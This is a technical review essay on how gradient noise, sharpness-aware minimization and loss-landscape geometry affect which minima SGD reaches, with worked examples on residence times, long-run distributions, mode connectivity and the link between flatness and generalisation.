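Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained image classifiers with SGD and switched to SAM near the end. For one network on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout. After the switch, the training loss at first grew exponentially, as it does in linear instability. They found no loss barrier along the straight line between the SGD and SAM solutions, and curvature fell gradually towards the SAM end. The networks had apparently moved to a flatter part of the same valley, although sampling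 the line at intervals could miss a very small basin.

Their theory extends the earlier stability limit for SGD. With h for the Frobenius norm of the Hessian and γ for the lower bound on the alignment factor, a minimum can be stable under SAM only if

h²·(1 + ρ²γh²/B) ≤ B/(η²γ)

Setting ρ to zero recovers the SGD limit, which is 100 for B = 100, η = 0.1 and γ = 1. Raising ρ to 0.1 lowers the limit to about 79. An SGD solution close to the SGD limit therefore becomes unstable as soon as training switches to SAM. The theory uses a simplified SAM whose uphill step is ρ times the gradient, so the step shrinks near the minimum.

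Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive a limit on the largest eigenvalue for the usual fixed-length step:

λ ≤ (BΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3)

Here Γ is an upper bound on the average gradient norm. Doubling ρ lowers this limit by about 21 per cent. The limit relies on a definition of stability that requires the expected loss to stay within a constant multiple of its starting value. A perturbation of fixed length violates that requirement for any iterate that starts close enough to a minimum, so the formula is better treated as a rough guide. In 900 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a larger ρ was associated with a lower largest eigenvalue across batch sizes and learning rates, but accuracy could fall when ρ was too large.

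SAM can also improve a network for reasons unrelated to the width of its basin. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue that SAM makes networks learn different features more evenly, which helps on data unlike the training set. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found that SAM often made performance worse on language tasks. It acted mainly on the statistics of the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and did little to smooth the learned function.

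### Adding Gaussian noise instead

A simpler way to perturb an optimiser is to add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every update, which is often called perturbed gradient descent. Langevin methods set σ = √(2ηT), which at low learning rates approximates the effect of a heat bath at temperature T.

Curvature has opposite effects on the hovering radius under injected noise and under SAM. The table compares the two at η = 0.01, with ρ = 0.1 for SAM and σ = 0.00007 for the Gaussian noise, which gives the same radius as SAM at a curvature of 1.

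| Curvature λ | Hovering radius, SAM | Hovering radius, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.0053 | 0.00016 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.00007 |

The displacements SAM adds grow with the curvature, while those from Gaussian noise stay the same size. But given enough time, Gaussian noise gets an iterate out of any stable well. With SAM and no noise, the iterate either leaves a parabolic well within a limited number of steps or never leaves.

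Langevin methods can still favour wide basins, because the Gibbs distribution gives more weight to regions of larger volume. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, simulated two wells of equal depth, one with a flat region twice as wide in every dimension. The wider region has twice the volume of the other in one dimension and 32 times the volume in five, and the preference for it grew with the number of dimensions in the simulations. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to SGD on a neural network, training was much the same as without it, and results on held-out data were slightly better.

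An optimiser can also add noise to the point where it measures the gradient, instead of to the update itself. In *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations*, Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra (2023) measure the gradient at a random point a distance ρ from the iterate, remove the component along the ordinary gradient, and add the rest to the descent step. Their method needs at most about ε⁻³ gradient calculations to reach an approximately flat minimum with error tolerance ε. For training losses, a method modelled on SAM needs only about ε⁻²/d when the number of parameters d is large. Both results assume that the iterate starts close to a connected set of minima, so the "escape" in the title means drifting along a valley, not leaving a basin.

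## How do repeated visits add up to a preference for wide wells?

The share of time an optimiser spends in a well depends on how often it enters and how long it stays, so long stays in wide wells can outweigh frequent visits to narrow ones. This share is also the probability that the optimiser is in that well if training stops at a random late step.

### A cycle of visits

The simplest model treats training as a series of independent visits. Each visit begins with a random draw, which selects well m with probability p_m. The iterate starts near the centre of that well, and the visit ends when it first reaches the edge. Probability theorists call such a process regenerative because it starts afresh with each visit.

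Let τ_m be the residence time in well m. After a large number n of cycles, the iterate has entered the well about n·p_m times and spent about n·p_m·τ_m steps there. Dividing by the total number of steps cancels n and gives the formula stated at the outset:

occupation share of well m = p_m·τ_m / (sum of p_k·τ_k over all wells k)

This is a case of the renewal-reward theorem. LibreTexts' *Renewal reward processes ensemble averages* gives the general result that, with probability one, the average reward per unit of time equals the average reward per cycle divided by the average length of a cycle. Here the reward is the number of steps spent in well m.

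The level well and the unstable well from the earlier calculations both have a radius of 1 and a per-step noise σ of 0.01. On each visit, the iterate stays for about 10,000 steps in the level well and about 40 in the unstable one. If it enters both equally often, it spends 0.4 per cent of its steps in the unstable well. If 99 per cent of entries are into unstable wells, that share rises to 28 per cent. The share would reach half only if the iterate entered unstable wells 250 times for every entry into a level well.

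### Level wells against unstable ones

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues use this model to argue that sharp wells lose nearly all of their share as the noise weakens. Their proposition assumes that every well has a positive chance of selection and that, for some constants c and C,

residence time in a flat well ≥ c·R²/σ²

residence time in a sharp, unstable well ≤ C·(1 + log(R/σ))

The proof takes two steps. The sharp wells' contribution to the formula is at most C·(1 + log(R/σ)), because their entry probabilities add up to no more than one. The denominator is at least the contribution of a single flat well, which is p·c·R²/σ² if the iterate enters that well with probability p. Dividing gives

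share of sharp wells ≤ (C/(c·p)) · (σ²/R²) · (1 + log(R/σ))

As σ falls, σ² shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows, so the bound goes to zero. The table applies the simple residence-time formulas to the same two kinds of well at three noise levels.

| Noise σ | Steps in level well | Steps in unstable well | Unstable share, equal entry | Unstable share, 99% of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
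| 0.1 | 100 | 16 | 14% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 64 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

The bound contains 1/p, so when entries into flat wells are rare, it is informative only if the noise is weak enough to compensate. It also describes an average over many cycles. If only 1 per cent of entries are into flat wells, the iterate makes an average of 99 visits to unstable wells before it first enters a flat one. At σ = 0.01 that takes about 4,000 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps would usually end without reaching a flat well.

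### Entry odds, starting points and radii

The proposition assumes the two residence-time bounds and does not derive them for any particular optimiser. It does not include SAM's perturbation length ρ. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues expect LLQR+SAM to shorten visits to sharp wells, but that expectation depends on their pothole criterion, and the proposition adds no support for it.

It also keeps the entry probabilities fixed as σ goes to zero. Weak noise might rarely carry the iterate over the pass to a flat well if a lower pass leads to a sharp one. Suppose the chance of entering a flat well of radius 1 falls as σ². The longer time the iterate spends there as the noise weakens then exactly offsets the rarer entries. At σ = 0.01 the iterate spends about 98 per cent of its steps in the unstable wells, and this share rises slightly as the noise weakens further.

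The assumption that every visit starts near the centre matters less. An iterate that has just crossed a pass is near the edge of its new well and may soon leave again. If it starts 90 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge, it stays for about 2,000 steps in the level well and about two in the unstable one, so the level well still has a large advantage.

The proposition's most serious limitation is that it gives both kinds of well the same exit radius R, so it compares their stability, not their width. At σ = 0.01, an unstable well with a radius of 10 holds the iterate for about 64 steps, while a level well with a radius of 0.1 holds it for about 100. The same argument would then imply a preference for the level well, although it is only a hundredth as wide.

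We can isolate the effect of width by comparing two equally stable wells, one with twice the radius of the other. The table assumes that the optimiser enters both wells equally often and that σ = 0.01.

| Kind of well | Radii | Steps in narrow well | Steps in wide well | Share of wide well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, \|a\| = 1.1 | 1 and 2 | 40 | 47 | 54% |
| Level | 1 and 2 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80% |
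| Stable, a = 0.99 | 2s and 4s | about 460 | about 100,000 | 99.5% |

Width hardly matters when the wells are unstable. When they are level, the ratio of their shares is the square of the ratio of their radii at any noise level. The preference for wider wells grows as the noise weakens only when the wells are stable.

### When the sharp well is stable

A well is unstable only if its curvature exceeds 2/η. Below that limit, a sharp well can hold the iterate longer than a much wider well with a level floor. Suppose ηλ = 1, so that each update cancels the whole previous displacement, and the sharp well has a radius of 0.05. If the random displacement at each step has a standard deviation of σ = 0.01, the iterate leaves only when a single displacement exceeds five standard deviations, which takes about 1.7 million steps on average. It leaves a level well with 20 times the radius after about 10,000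 steps. If the iterate enters both wells equally often, it spends more than 99 per cent of its steps in the narrow one, and weaker noise raises that share further.

Gradient descent and plain LLQR never left the sharp basin on Dufort-Labbé and colleagues' toy surface, so for them it is a well of this kind. The logarithmic bound therefore cannot describe those two optimisers there, and the proposition does not predict that they would favour the flat basin.

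However, a wide well is rarely perfectly flat. With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the well of radius 1 is also stable, and the iterate stays in it for about 4 × 10⁴⁴ steps. When both wells are stable, the length of a visit to either one grows exponentially as the noise weakens. If the optimiser enters both wells equally often, it spends most of its time in the one with the larger exponent.

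### Wells with neighbours

An iterate that leaves a well usually enters a neighbouring one, so the next well depends on the last. A Markov chain can represent this. Let p_ij be the probability that an iterate leaving well i enters well j next. In the long run, the fraction π_j of all visits that go to well j satisfies

π_j = sum of π_i·p_ij over all wells i

Well j's occupation share is then π_j·τ_j divided by the sum of the same product over all wells. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science give this formula for chains in which every state can eventually be reached from every other.

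With only two wells, the iterate must alternate between them, so it enters both equally often and only the residence times determine the share of steps it spends in each. A large imbalance in entries requires many sharp wells, or sharp wells that lead mostly to one another. For example, with two unstable wells, one level well and the earlier residence times of 40 and 10,000 steps, the iterate would spend 0.8 per cent of its steps in the unstable pair if each entry were an independent draw with equal odds. If 99 per cent of exits from either unstable well led to the other, it would spend 29 per cent of its steps there.

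The landscape also links entry odds to residence times, so we can't choose them separately. Consider two wells that share a pass, under noise of equal strength everywhere with temperature T. By Kramers' formula, the ratio of their occupation shares is

τ_1/τ_2 = √(λ_2/λ_1) · exp((L_2 − L_1)/T)

where L_1 and L_2 are the losses at the two minima. The height of the pass cancels, because raising it lengthens both stays by the same factor. For equally deep wells, the formula gives the same preference for larger volume as Langevin methods. Under this kind of noise, a high barrier delays the iterate's exit from a well without increasing the well's share of a sufficiently long run.

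Under clipped heavy-tailed noise, the optimiser's moves between minima also form a Markov chain. Wang and Rhee show that the widest minima act as absorbing states of this chain on the relevant time scale.

### The long-run distribution of SGD

In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) generalise this picture to landscapes with many minima and to noise that varies with position. They divide the points where the gradient is zero into connected sets, such as single minima, valleys of minima and saddle points. They define V_ij as the smallest Freidlin–Wentzell action of any path from set i to set j, with the batch size included in the action. A transition from i to j has probability roughly exp(−V_ij/η).

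To find the long-run share of set i, draw one arrow out of every other set so that following the arrows always leads to i. Such a diagram is called a spanning tree. The share of i is proportional to the sum, over all these trees, of the product of the transition probabilities along the arrows. When η is small, the cheapest tree dominates that sum. The energy E_i is the total cost of this cheapest tree, and

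long-run share of set i ∝ exp(−E_i/η), approximately

This resembles the Gibbs distribution, with the learning rate as the temperature and E in place of the loss. If there are two wells and we ignore the saddle between them, the only tree that leads to well 1 is the single arrow from well 2 to well 1. The energy of well 1 is therefore V_21, which measures how hard it is to leave well 2.

Azizian and colleagues also prove that SGD spends nearly all of its time close to points of zero gradient when η is small, and that for every saddle point or maximum there is a set of minima that it visits exponentially more often. Among the minima, it concentrates on those with the lowest energy. Which minima have the lowest energy depends on the noise.

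If the gradient noise is Gaussian with the same variance C/B in every direction and at every position, the energy is 2B·L_i/C plus a constant, so the minimum with the lowest loss dominates. For wells of unequal depth, any preference for width appears only as a factor in front of the exponential, as in the two-well formula.

Noise that grows with both loss and curvature can reverse the order. The earlier power law gives an exit cost of (B/λ)·ln(L_b/L), where L and L_b are the losses at the minimum and the pass. Take two wells that share a pass at a loss of 1, with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01:

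| | Loss at minimum | Curvature | Cost of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat well | 0.2 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Sharp well | 0.1 | 20 | 0.12 |

The energies of the two wells differ by about 0.207, which is 20.7 when divided by the learning rate. The flat well's share is therefore about e^20.7, or a billion, times that of the sharp one, although its minimum has twice the loss. Azizian and colleagues prove more generally that a minimum dominates, even when it is not the deepest, if it is flat enough or has little enough noise compared with the rest of the landscape. This is because every tree that points to a different minimum must contain an arrow out of this one, so making it flatter or less noisy raises the energy of every other minimum.

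One illustration of the theory uses the Himmelblau function, a two-dimensional test function with four minima, and takes 1,000 samples of SGD after 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The samples gather around the minima as predicted. But the loss is zero at all four minima, so under uniform noise their energies are equal. The example therefore illustrates concentration near minima much better than it tests a preference among minima with different energies.

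The theorems also require some noise in every direction at every point, so they do not cover a network that fits every example exactly. The noise vanishes at such a network's global minima, so SGD may never leave them, and there would then be no further visits to average over. The researchers' later paper cites a proof by Wojtowytsch that, with enough noise elsewhere, SGD reaches the neighbourhood of such a minimum, becomes trapped and converges.

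### Minima with equal energy

Several minima may share the lowest energy. For this case, Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar (2026), in *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon*, propose that each minimum's share is proportional to

1/√(det of the Hessian of the energy)

at low learning rates. They take this as an explanation of SGD's preference for flat minima. With uniform noise, the energy is proportional to the loss, and the rule agrees with the two-well formula.

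However, the rule doesn't follow from the theorem that Athreya and colleagues build on. That theorem fixes each share only up to a factor of exp(ε/η), where ε is a small tolerance. As η falls, this factor can exceed any fixed ratio between two determinants. The rule also concerns the curvature of the energy, which can differ greatly from the curvature of the loss. For example, if the noise variance is proportional to the curvature of the loss, that curvature cancels out of the energy needed to leave a parabolic well, as in the earlier escape law. The rule would then give sharp and flat minima the same share.

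### How long is the long run?

A lower learning rate strengthens the preference, but the iterate takes much longer to show it. Suppose two wells have uniform noise and, as before, curvatures of magnitude 1 at the minima and the pass. At a learning rate of 0.01, let their barriers be 5 and 7 times the temperature.

| Learning rate | Steps in shallow well | Steps in deep well | Share of deep well |
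|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93,000 | 690,000 | 88% |
| 0.005 | 28 million | 1.5 billion | 98% |

At the lower rate, a run of a million steps would usually end in the well where it started, so the long-run shares would be almost useless for predicting its outcome.

*The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, a 2025 paper by the same four researchers, estimates how long SGD takes to reach the minimum with the lowest loss. For a low learning rate, they prove upper and lower bounds that both grow as

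exp(E/η)

where E now depends on the starting point as well as the landscape and the noise. The costliest trap that the iterate is likely enough to enter on the way determines E, even if a more direct route avoids it.

The main example has three minima in a row. The iterate starts in the middle one, with the global minimum on one side and a trap on the other. The trap is deeper than the starting well, and the pass to it is lower than the pass to the global minimum, so the iterate tends to fall into the trap, climb back to the middle and fall in again.

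Let the gradient noise have variance v in each direction. A single stay in the trap lasts about exp(2·(height of the low pass above the trap)/(ηv)) steps. The number of such stays before the iterate crosses the high pass grows as exp(2·(height of the high pass above the low one)/(ηv)). Multiplying the two adds the heights:

average time ≈ exp(2·(height of the high pass above the trap)/(ηv))

The researchers ran SGD 500 times at each of several learning rates. The logarithm of the average time was close to linear in 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted the results with an R² of 0.97. At a given learning rate, the times formed two groups, so the average describes neither group well. The groups roughly matched runs that went directly to the global minimum and runs that first fell into the trap.

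Reaching the lowest loss is a different goal from reaching a wide well, but the general version of the theorem lets us choose any collection of zero-gradient sets as the target. It could therefore give the time to reach the widest minima, if we knew where they were and how hard the passes between them were to cross.

Both papers assume a constant learning rate. If the rate instead falls towards zero, SGD settles in one place that depends on where it started, so the long-run shares no longer apply.

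Traps may also be absent in very large networks. The 2025 paper cites proofs that, under certain conditions, a network has only global minima if one of its hidden layers has at least as many units as there are training examples. The exponent E is then zero, and the time to reach a global minimum no longer grows exponentially with 1/η. If the global minima are also connected, SGD can drift to flatter ones along the valley they form, without repeatedly entering and leaving wells.

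## Do neural networks hop between basins, and do they end up in better ones?

Early in training, gradient noise changes which minimum a network ends up in. The evidence that it does this by carrying the network over loss barriers is much weaker, and the resulting flatter minima do not reliably give better predictions on new data.

### Switching off the noise

Yang and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. They applied their method of switching off the noise at successive checkpoints, examined every noiseless continuation at step 2,000, and repeated the procedure 20 times.

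To decide whether two continuations had reached the same valley, they compared the networks' mistakes, not their weights. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the output, so two weight vectors can be far apart and still describe the same network. If E_i is the set of test images that end point i misclassifies, the Jaccard similarity of two end points is

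similarity = (number of images in both E_i and E_j) / (number of images in E_i or E_j)

Two networks that each misclassify 100 images, 80 of them in common, have a similarity of 80/120, or 0.67. The freezing time is the earliest checkpoint from which every pair of later end points meets a chosen similarity threshold.

Branches from early checkpoints ended in clearly different solutions. Later branches ended in flatter solutions with lower test loss, until both flatness and test loss levelled off around the freezing time. Flatness here is the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Across the continuations of the reference run, a linear fit on flatness accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in test loss. In most settings, freezing happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly.

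Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same starting weights. The freezing time, multiplied by the learning rate to account for faster progress at higher rates, rose with the noise scale η/B (learning rate divided by batch size). Noisier runs also ended at points that were more widely scattered and flatter on average. The researchers also present a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 as a sign that the result is general.

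Some of the extra flatness could have other causes. Full-batch descent is unstable at minima with a curvature above 20 when the learning rate is 0.1, and above 1,000 when it is 0.002. This linear instability alone would favour flatter results at higher learning rates. Cross-entropy curvature also falls as a network becomes more confident about examples it already gets right, so later branches would look flatter if they reached step 2,000 with a lower training loss.

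### Why more noise leads to flatter valleys

In the two-valley model of Yang and colleagues, a single valley forks into two branches as training proceeds. Both branches then flatten, and the barrier ΔL between them rises from zero. The branches are always equally deep, but the sharp one has γ times the curvature of the flat one. Noise variance is proportional to curvature, so it is also γ times as high in the sharp branch.

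Let ν be the noise level, which is proportional to η/B, and let λ be the curvature of the sharp branch. The barrier out of the sharp branch, measured in units of the temperature there, is

q = ΔL/(νλ)

For the flat branch the same ratio is γq. If the landscape stayed fixed, Kramers' rates would give the long-run probability of being in the flat branch as

P_flat ≈ 1/(1 + γ^(−1/2)·exp(−(γ − 1)q))

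More noise lowers q, which weakens the preference for the flat branch. For example, with γ = 1.5 and q = 4, the flat branch has a 90 per cent share, and doubling the noise reduces this to 77 per cent. In the training runs, however, more noise led to flatter results.

Yang and colleagues resolve the puzzle by letting the landscape change. Hops stop once the barrier is too high for the temperature, and the network keeps whatever odds applied at that moment. Stronger noise postpones the moment until the barrier is higher. If this delay only made up for the extra noise, q at freezing would be the same at every noise level. But stronger noise also makes q rise more slowly during training, which leaves more time for a last, unlikely hop. Freezing therefore happens at a slightly larger q:

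q at freezing ≈ ln(√ν/c)

where c combines the model's constants, including the speed of training. Putting this into the formula for the fixed landscape gives

P_flat ≈ 1/(1 + γ^(−1/2)·(√ν/c)^(1 − γ))

Because γ is above one, this probability rises with noise. In the example, doubling the noise raises q at freezing from 4 to about 4.35 and the flat branch's share from 90 to 91.5 per cent.

The gain is small because q depends only on the logarithm of the noise. In 2,000 simulations per setting, the share of runs that ended in the flat branch rose much more sharply. Half of those runs began in each branch, so with too little noise for any run to hop, 50 per cent would end in the flat branch. Part of the rise may therefore come from whether runs hop at all rather than from when they freeze.

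### Does a new end point mean a crossed barrier?

Branching to noiseless descent shows that the iterate's destination has changed, but the iterate need not have climbed over a barrier. High on a slope above a fork, a small sideways displacement can determine which branch the iterate descends into, even though the loss falls throughout. The two-valley model has no barrier at the fork and only a low one just beyond it.

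Slow drift along a single valley would also change where a network ends up. *Flat oceans* (2026) compared pairs of MNIST networks trained from a shared checkpoint. Most pairs had low loss and low error all along the straight line between them, but the outputs varied visibly along it. Networks in one connected low-loss region can therefore make different mistakes.

The definition of freezing has a related weakness. Checkpoints near the end of a run have little training left to diverge, so their end points should resemble one another even if no barrier holds them. A gradually slowing drift could produce the same block of similar solutions.

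To show that SGD crossed a barrier between basins, an experimenter would need to find the lowest pass between two successive end points and show that the loss during the SGD run started below that pass and then rose to its height. Yang and colleagues found barriers on the straight lines between the end points of separate runs, but a curved path might avoid those barriers, and separate runs may differ more than successive branches of the same run.

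### The loss along a training run

Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *A Walk with SGD*, looked for barriers directly by computing the full training loss at ten points between the parameters before and after each SGD step. They counted a barrier if the loss at any of these points was higher than at both ends. With VGG-11 and ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10, they found none in the 450 steps of epoch 1 or of epoch 10. In epoch 100, they counted 13 for VGG-11 and 23 for ResNet-56. For VGG-11, these barriers were very low compared with the loss at the time.

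Along most steps, the loss instead dipped, falling and then rising again. Xing and colleagues concluded that SGD bounces between the walls of a valley, some way above its floor. The lowest points of successive dips went up and down under SGD but fell steadily under full-batch descent, so the floor is apparently bumpy and SGD travels above the bumps.

This picture could explain Yang and colleagues' experiment even if the iterate never climbs out of a pit. If the iterate moves along a valley above a row of pits, switching off the noise at different moments would drop it into different pits.

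The step-by-step test detects single-jump escapes well but can miss slow ones. If an iterate takes 50 steps to climb to a pass and 50 to descend, only the step over the top can cross a point with higher loss than both its ends. Xing and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against frequent jumps through walls than against occasional crossings of the kind Kramers described.

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, also published in 2018, gives another reason why early hops between basins might not require climbing a barrier. It reports curved low-loss paths between minima that SGD had found separately. The highest loss on the paths was close to the loss at the minima, and barriers seemed to disappear as networks became wider and deeper. The paths were at least 50 per cent longer than the straight lines between the minima.

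Among the deep networks tested, the training loss fell below the average height of these passes earliest in a ResNet-56, after 52 per cent of the run, and latest in a DenseNet, after 78 per cent. Before that point, an iterate could in principle descend to one minimum and follow the path to another without exceeding the loss it started with. The loss barriers between final minima are therefore too low to confine the iterate for much of training.

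Later work limits what we can conclude from such paths. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) notes that two ResNet-50 networks reported as connected had both been fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so they were not independent. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says that straight low-loss paths typically require either a shared early trajectory or a reordering of neurons. *BUMP* (2026) describes how reordering one network's neurons to match another's can bring the barrier between them close to zero. Part of the barrier between separate runs may therefore come from the arbitrary order of their neurons.

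### Copies that share an early trajectory

If SGD kept hopping between basins, two copies of a partly trained network should drift into different ones when they see the data in different orders. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this by partly training a network, making two copies, and finishing each with a different data order and different random image alterations. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the finished copies' weights. They called the network stable if the highest error on the line was less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two copies.

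| Network and data | Share of training after which copies stay connected |
|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0% (connected from the start) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

When they copied the larger networks at the very start, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. The table uses test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any point they examined.

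Copies made later also have less time to separate. Frankle and colleagues therefore trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps again, restarting the learning-rate schedule from its original high value. The results were indistinguishable from those without the restart. The copies still had not ended up in disconnected regions, which is strong evidence against continued hopping in these networks.

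The same pattern had appeared in *Theory II* (2017), which restarted SGD from various stages of one CIFAR-10 run. That paper found that a perturbation of a given size changed the trajectory less as training went on. Later tests varied the disturbance more carefully:

- *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) removed all other training noise after copying, so that a perturbation at a chosen step was the only difference between the copies. It also cites 2023 work in which lower learning rates, larger batches and a gradual warm-up made networks stable sooner, which fits the later freezing that Yang and colleagues saw under stronger noise.
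- *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) added random perturbations during training, before the main components of the weight matrices had settled. Larger perturbations produced higher barriers between the final networks.
- *Flat oceans* trained its pairs with Adam up to epoch 500, and found much higher barriers between separately trained networks than within most of these pairs.

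Evidence that networks explore early and then commit to a basin therefore extends well beyond the small MNIST network of Yang and colleagues, but the cause of the commitment is less certain. ResNet-20 was committed after 3 per cent of training, whereas the loss of the related ResNet-56 stayed above the passes between basins until halfway through training. The two results come from different datasets, but they suggest that something other than a high loss barrier keeps the copies together.

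### Confinement without a loss barrier

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) propose that curvature confines the optimiser. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and found low-loss paths between the minima. The loss on the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply towards the middle.

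The mechanism is the drift described earlier for valleys of varying curvature. If g(y) is the curvature across the path at position y, a heat bath of temperature T produces an average force along the path of −½T·g′/g. This is the downhill force of an effective barrier

(T/2)·ln g(y)

Di Carlo and colleagues give T·ln g, twice as high, because they leave out the ½ when they average the force. Each steep direction adds ½T·ln g to the barrier. If ten directions have four times the curvature in the middle of the path, the barrier is 5T·ln 4, or about 6.9T, which multiplies the waiting time by about 1,000. Raising the temperature raises this barrier in proportion, so in a heat bath extra noise would not reduce that factor.

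To measure the effect, they started networks partway along a path and projected every SGD update back onto it. The networks returned to the nearer, flatter end, even where the loss rose on the way. They returned faster with smaller batches, and also with higher learning rates after correcting for the longer steps those rates produce. When copies of a network shared their first few epochs of training and then split, the curvature barriers between them remained even if the split came late enough for the loss barriers to have disappeared.

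Without the projection, SGD left the path. The experiment therefore shows which way noise pushes along the path, but not that a network in ordinary training would return to the minimum at the path's end.

### The same function with a different curvature

Whether a preference for wide basins improves a network depends on whether width says anything about its predictions. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument, from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, is the main reason for doubt. If the earlier ReLU unit with output b·max(0, a·x) has to produce 1 for x = 1, its loss for positive a is the same as in Hofmann's two-weight network. All the minima, where b = 1/a, give the same output for every possible input, but their curvature differs:

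| a | b | Curvature a² + b² | Change in b that reduces the output to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 10,000 | 0.01 |

In the last column, width changes along with curvature. A network can therefore make exactly the same predictions in a narrow, sharp place as in a wide, flat one.

For the same reason, training can make a network flatter without improving it. Label noise, for example, moves this unit towards a = b = 1 and lowers the curvature without changing any predictions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such rescaling explains part of the flattening during their noiseless continuations, but argue that it affects all branches similarly and so cannot explain why later branches ended up flatter.

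### Measures that allow for rescaling

One reply is to measure curvature relative to how much a change in the weights alters the network's predictions. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define sharpness as

Tr(G⁻¹H)

where G is the Fisher information matrix. Rescaling the weights changes G and H in the same way, so the effects cancel. Ahmed and colleagues report that this measure tracked test performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ways that ordinary sharpness did not.

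The definition has two problems. In the networks that prompted it, moving along a rescaling direction changes no prediction, so G is zero in that direction and has no inverse, although the theorem assumes that it has one. Wherever the Fisher identity holds, H equals G, so the measure would equal the number of parameters at every minimum.

In practice, they use only the diagonals of both matrices and add a small constant to the diagonal of G, which they say makes the measure only approximately invariant. With a constant of 0.01, the ReLU unit scores 1.98 at a = 1 and 1.50 at a = 10. The empirical results may still be useful, but they don't test the exact quantity in the theorem.

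Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, give a more direct account of why curvature might matter. The training and test data differ, so their losses have slightly different minima. If s is the shift from the training minimum to the nearest test minimum, and H_test is the Hessian of the test loss there, then

test loss at the training minimum ≈ lowest nearby test loss + ½sᵀH_test s

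Rescaling does not affect the last term because the changes in shift and curvature cancel. Suppose the ReLU unit should output 1.1 on the test data, and only b moves. At a = 1, the shift is 0.1 and the curvature along b is 1, so the extra test loss is 0.005. At a = 10, the shift is 0.01 and the curvature is 100, which again gives 0.005. Higher curvature therefore raises the test loss only if the shift does not shrink enough to compensate.

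Bradley and colleagues measured the shift between training and test minima, and the curvature along the line joining them, in VGG16 and ResNet10 networks. Noisier SGD found training minima with lower curvature along that line and lower test loss. In VGG16, the shift grew with noise, but the curvature fell enough that the extra test loss caused by the shift still shrank. The curvature term contributed more to the test loss than the lowest nearby test loss did. These measurements support a link between test loss and curvature along this particular line, which nobody can identify during training without the test data.

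### Do flatter networks make fewer errors?

Rescaling can make the ReLU unit as sharp as we like, but it can't lower the curvature below 2. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, use this asymmetry to defend part of the link between flatness and generalisation. They ask whether a network that fits the training data but predicts badly can ever be among the flattest networks that fit, rather than comparing any two networks.

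Vardhan and colleagues study two-layer networks with at least as many hidden units as training examples. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels depend on only a few directions of the input. In one class of bad networks, the hidden weights point away from those directions. For ReLU units, they prove that every network in this class, however it is rescaled, is at least about √n times as sharp as the flattest network, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

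Under further conditions, including low label noise and labels that the network can approximate well, they prove that all the flattest networks predict well. The theorem does not cover moderately flat networks or show that SGD reaches the flattest ones.

In other constructions, some of the flattest solutions predict badly. Vardhan and colleagues discuss two such results, one from 2023 for two-layer networks on the XOR problem, in which a label depends on whether two inputs agree, and one from 2025 for smooth convex losses. Both rely on inputs with only two possible values per coordinate, and the later one also uses a specially designed loss. They show that flatness does not guarantee good predictions in general, but they don't show how often flat solutions predict badly on natural data. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in 2023 that, for trained networks, the correlation between flatness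 and test performance depends on the choice of model.

Yang and colleagues found similarly mixed results. Later branches had lower test loss, but test loss can change without a matching change in test accuracy. Late in training, test loss rose again while accuracy stayed level, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily as the network's outputs become extreme. Across the grid of learning rates and batch sizes, flatness increased with noise, but test accuracy varied only slightly.

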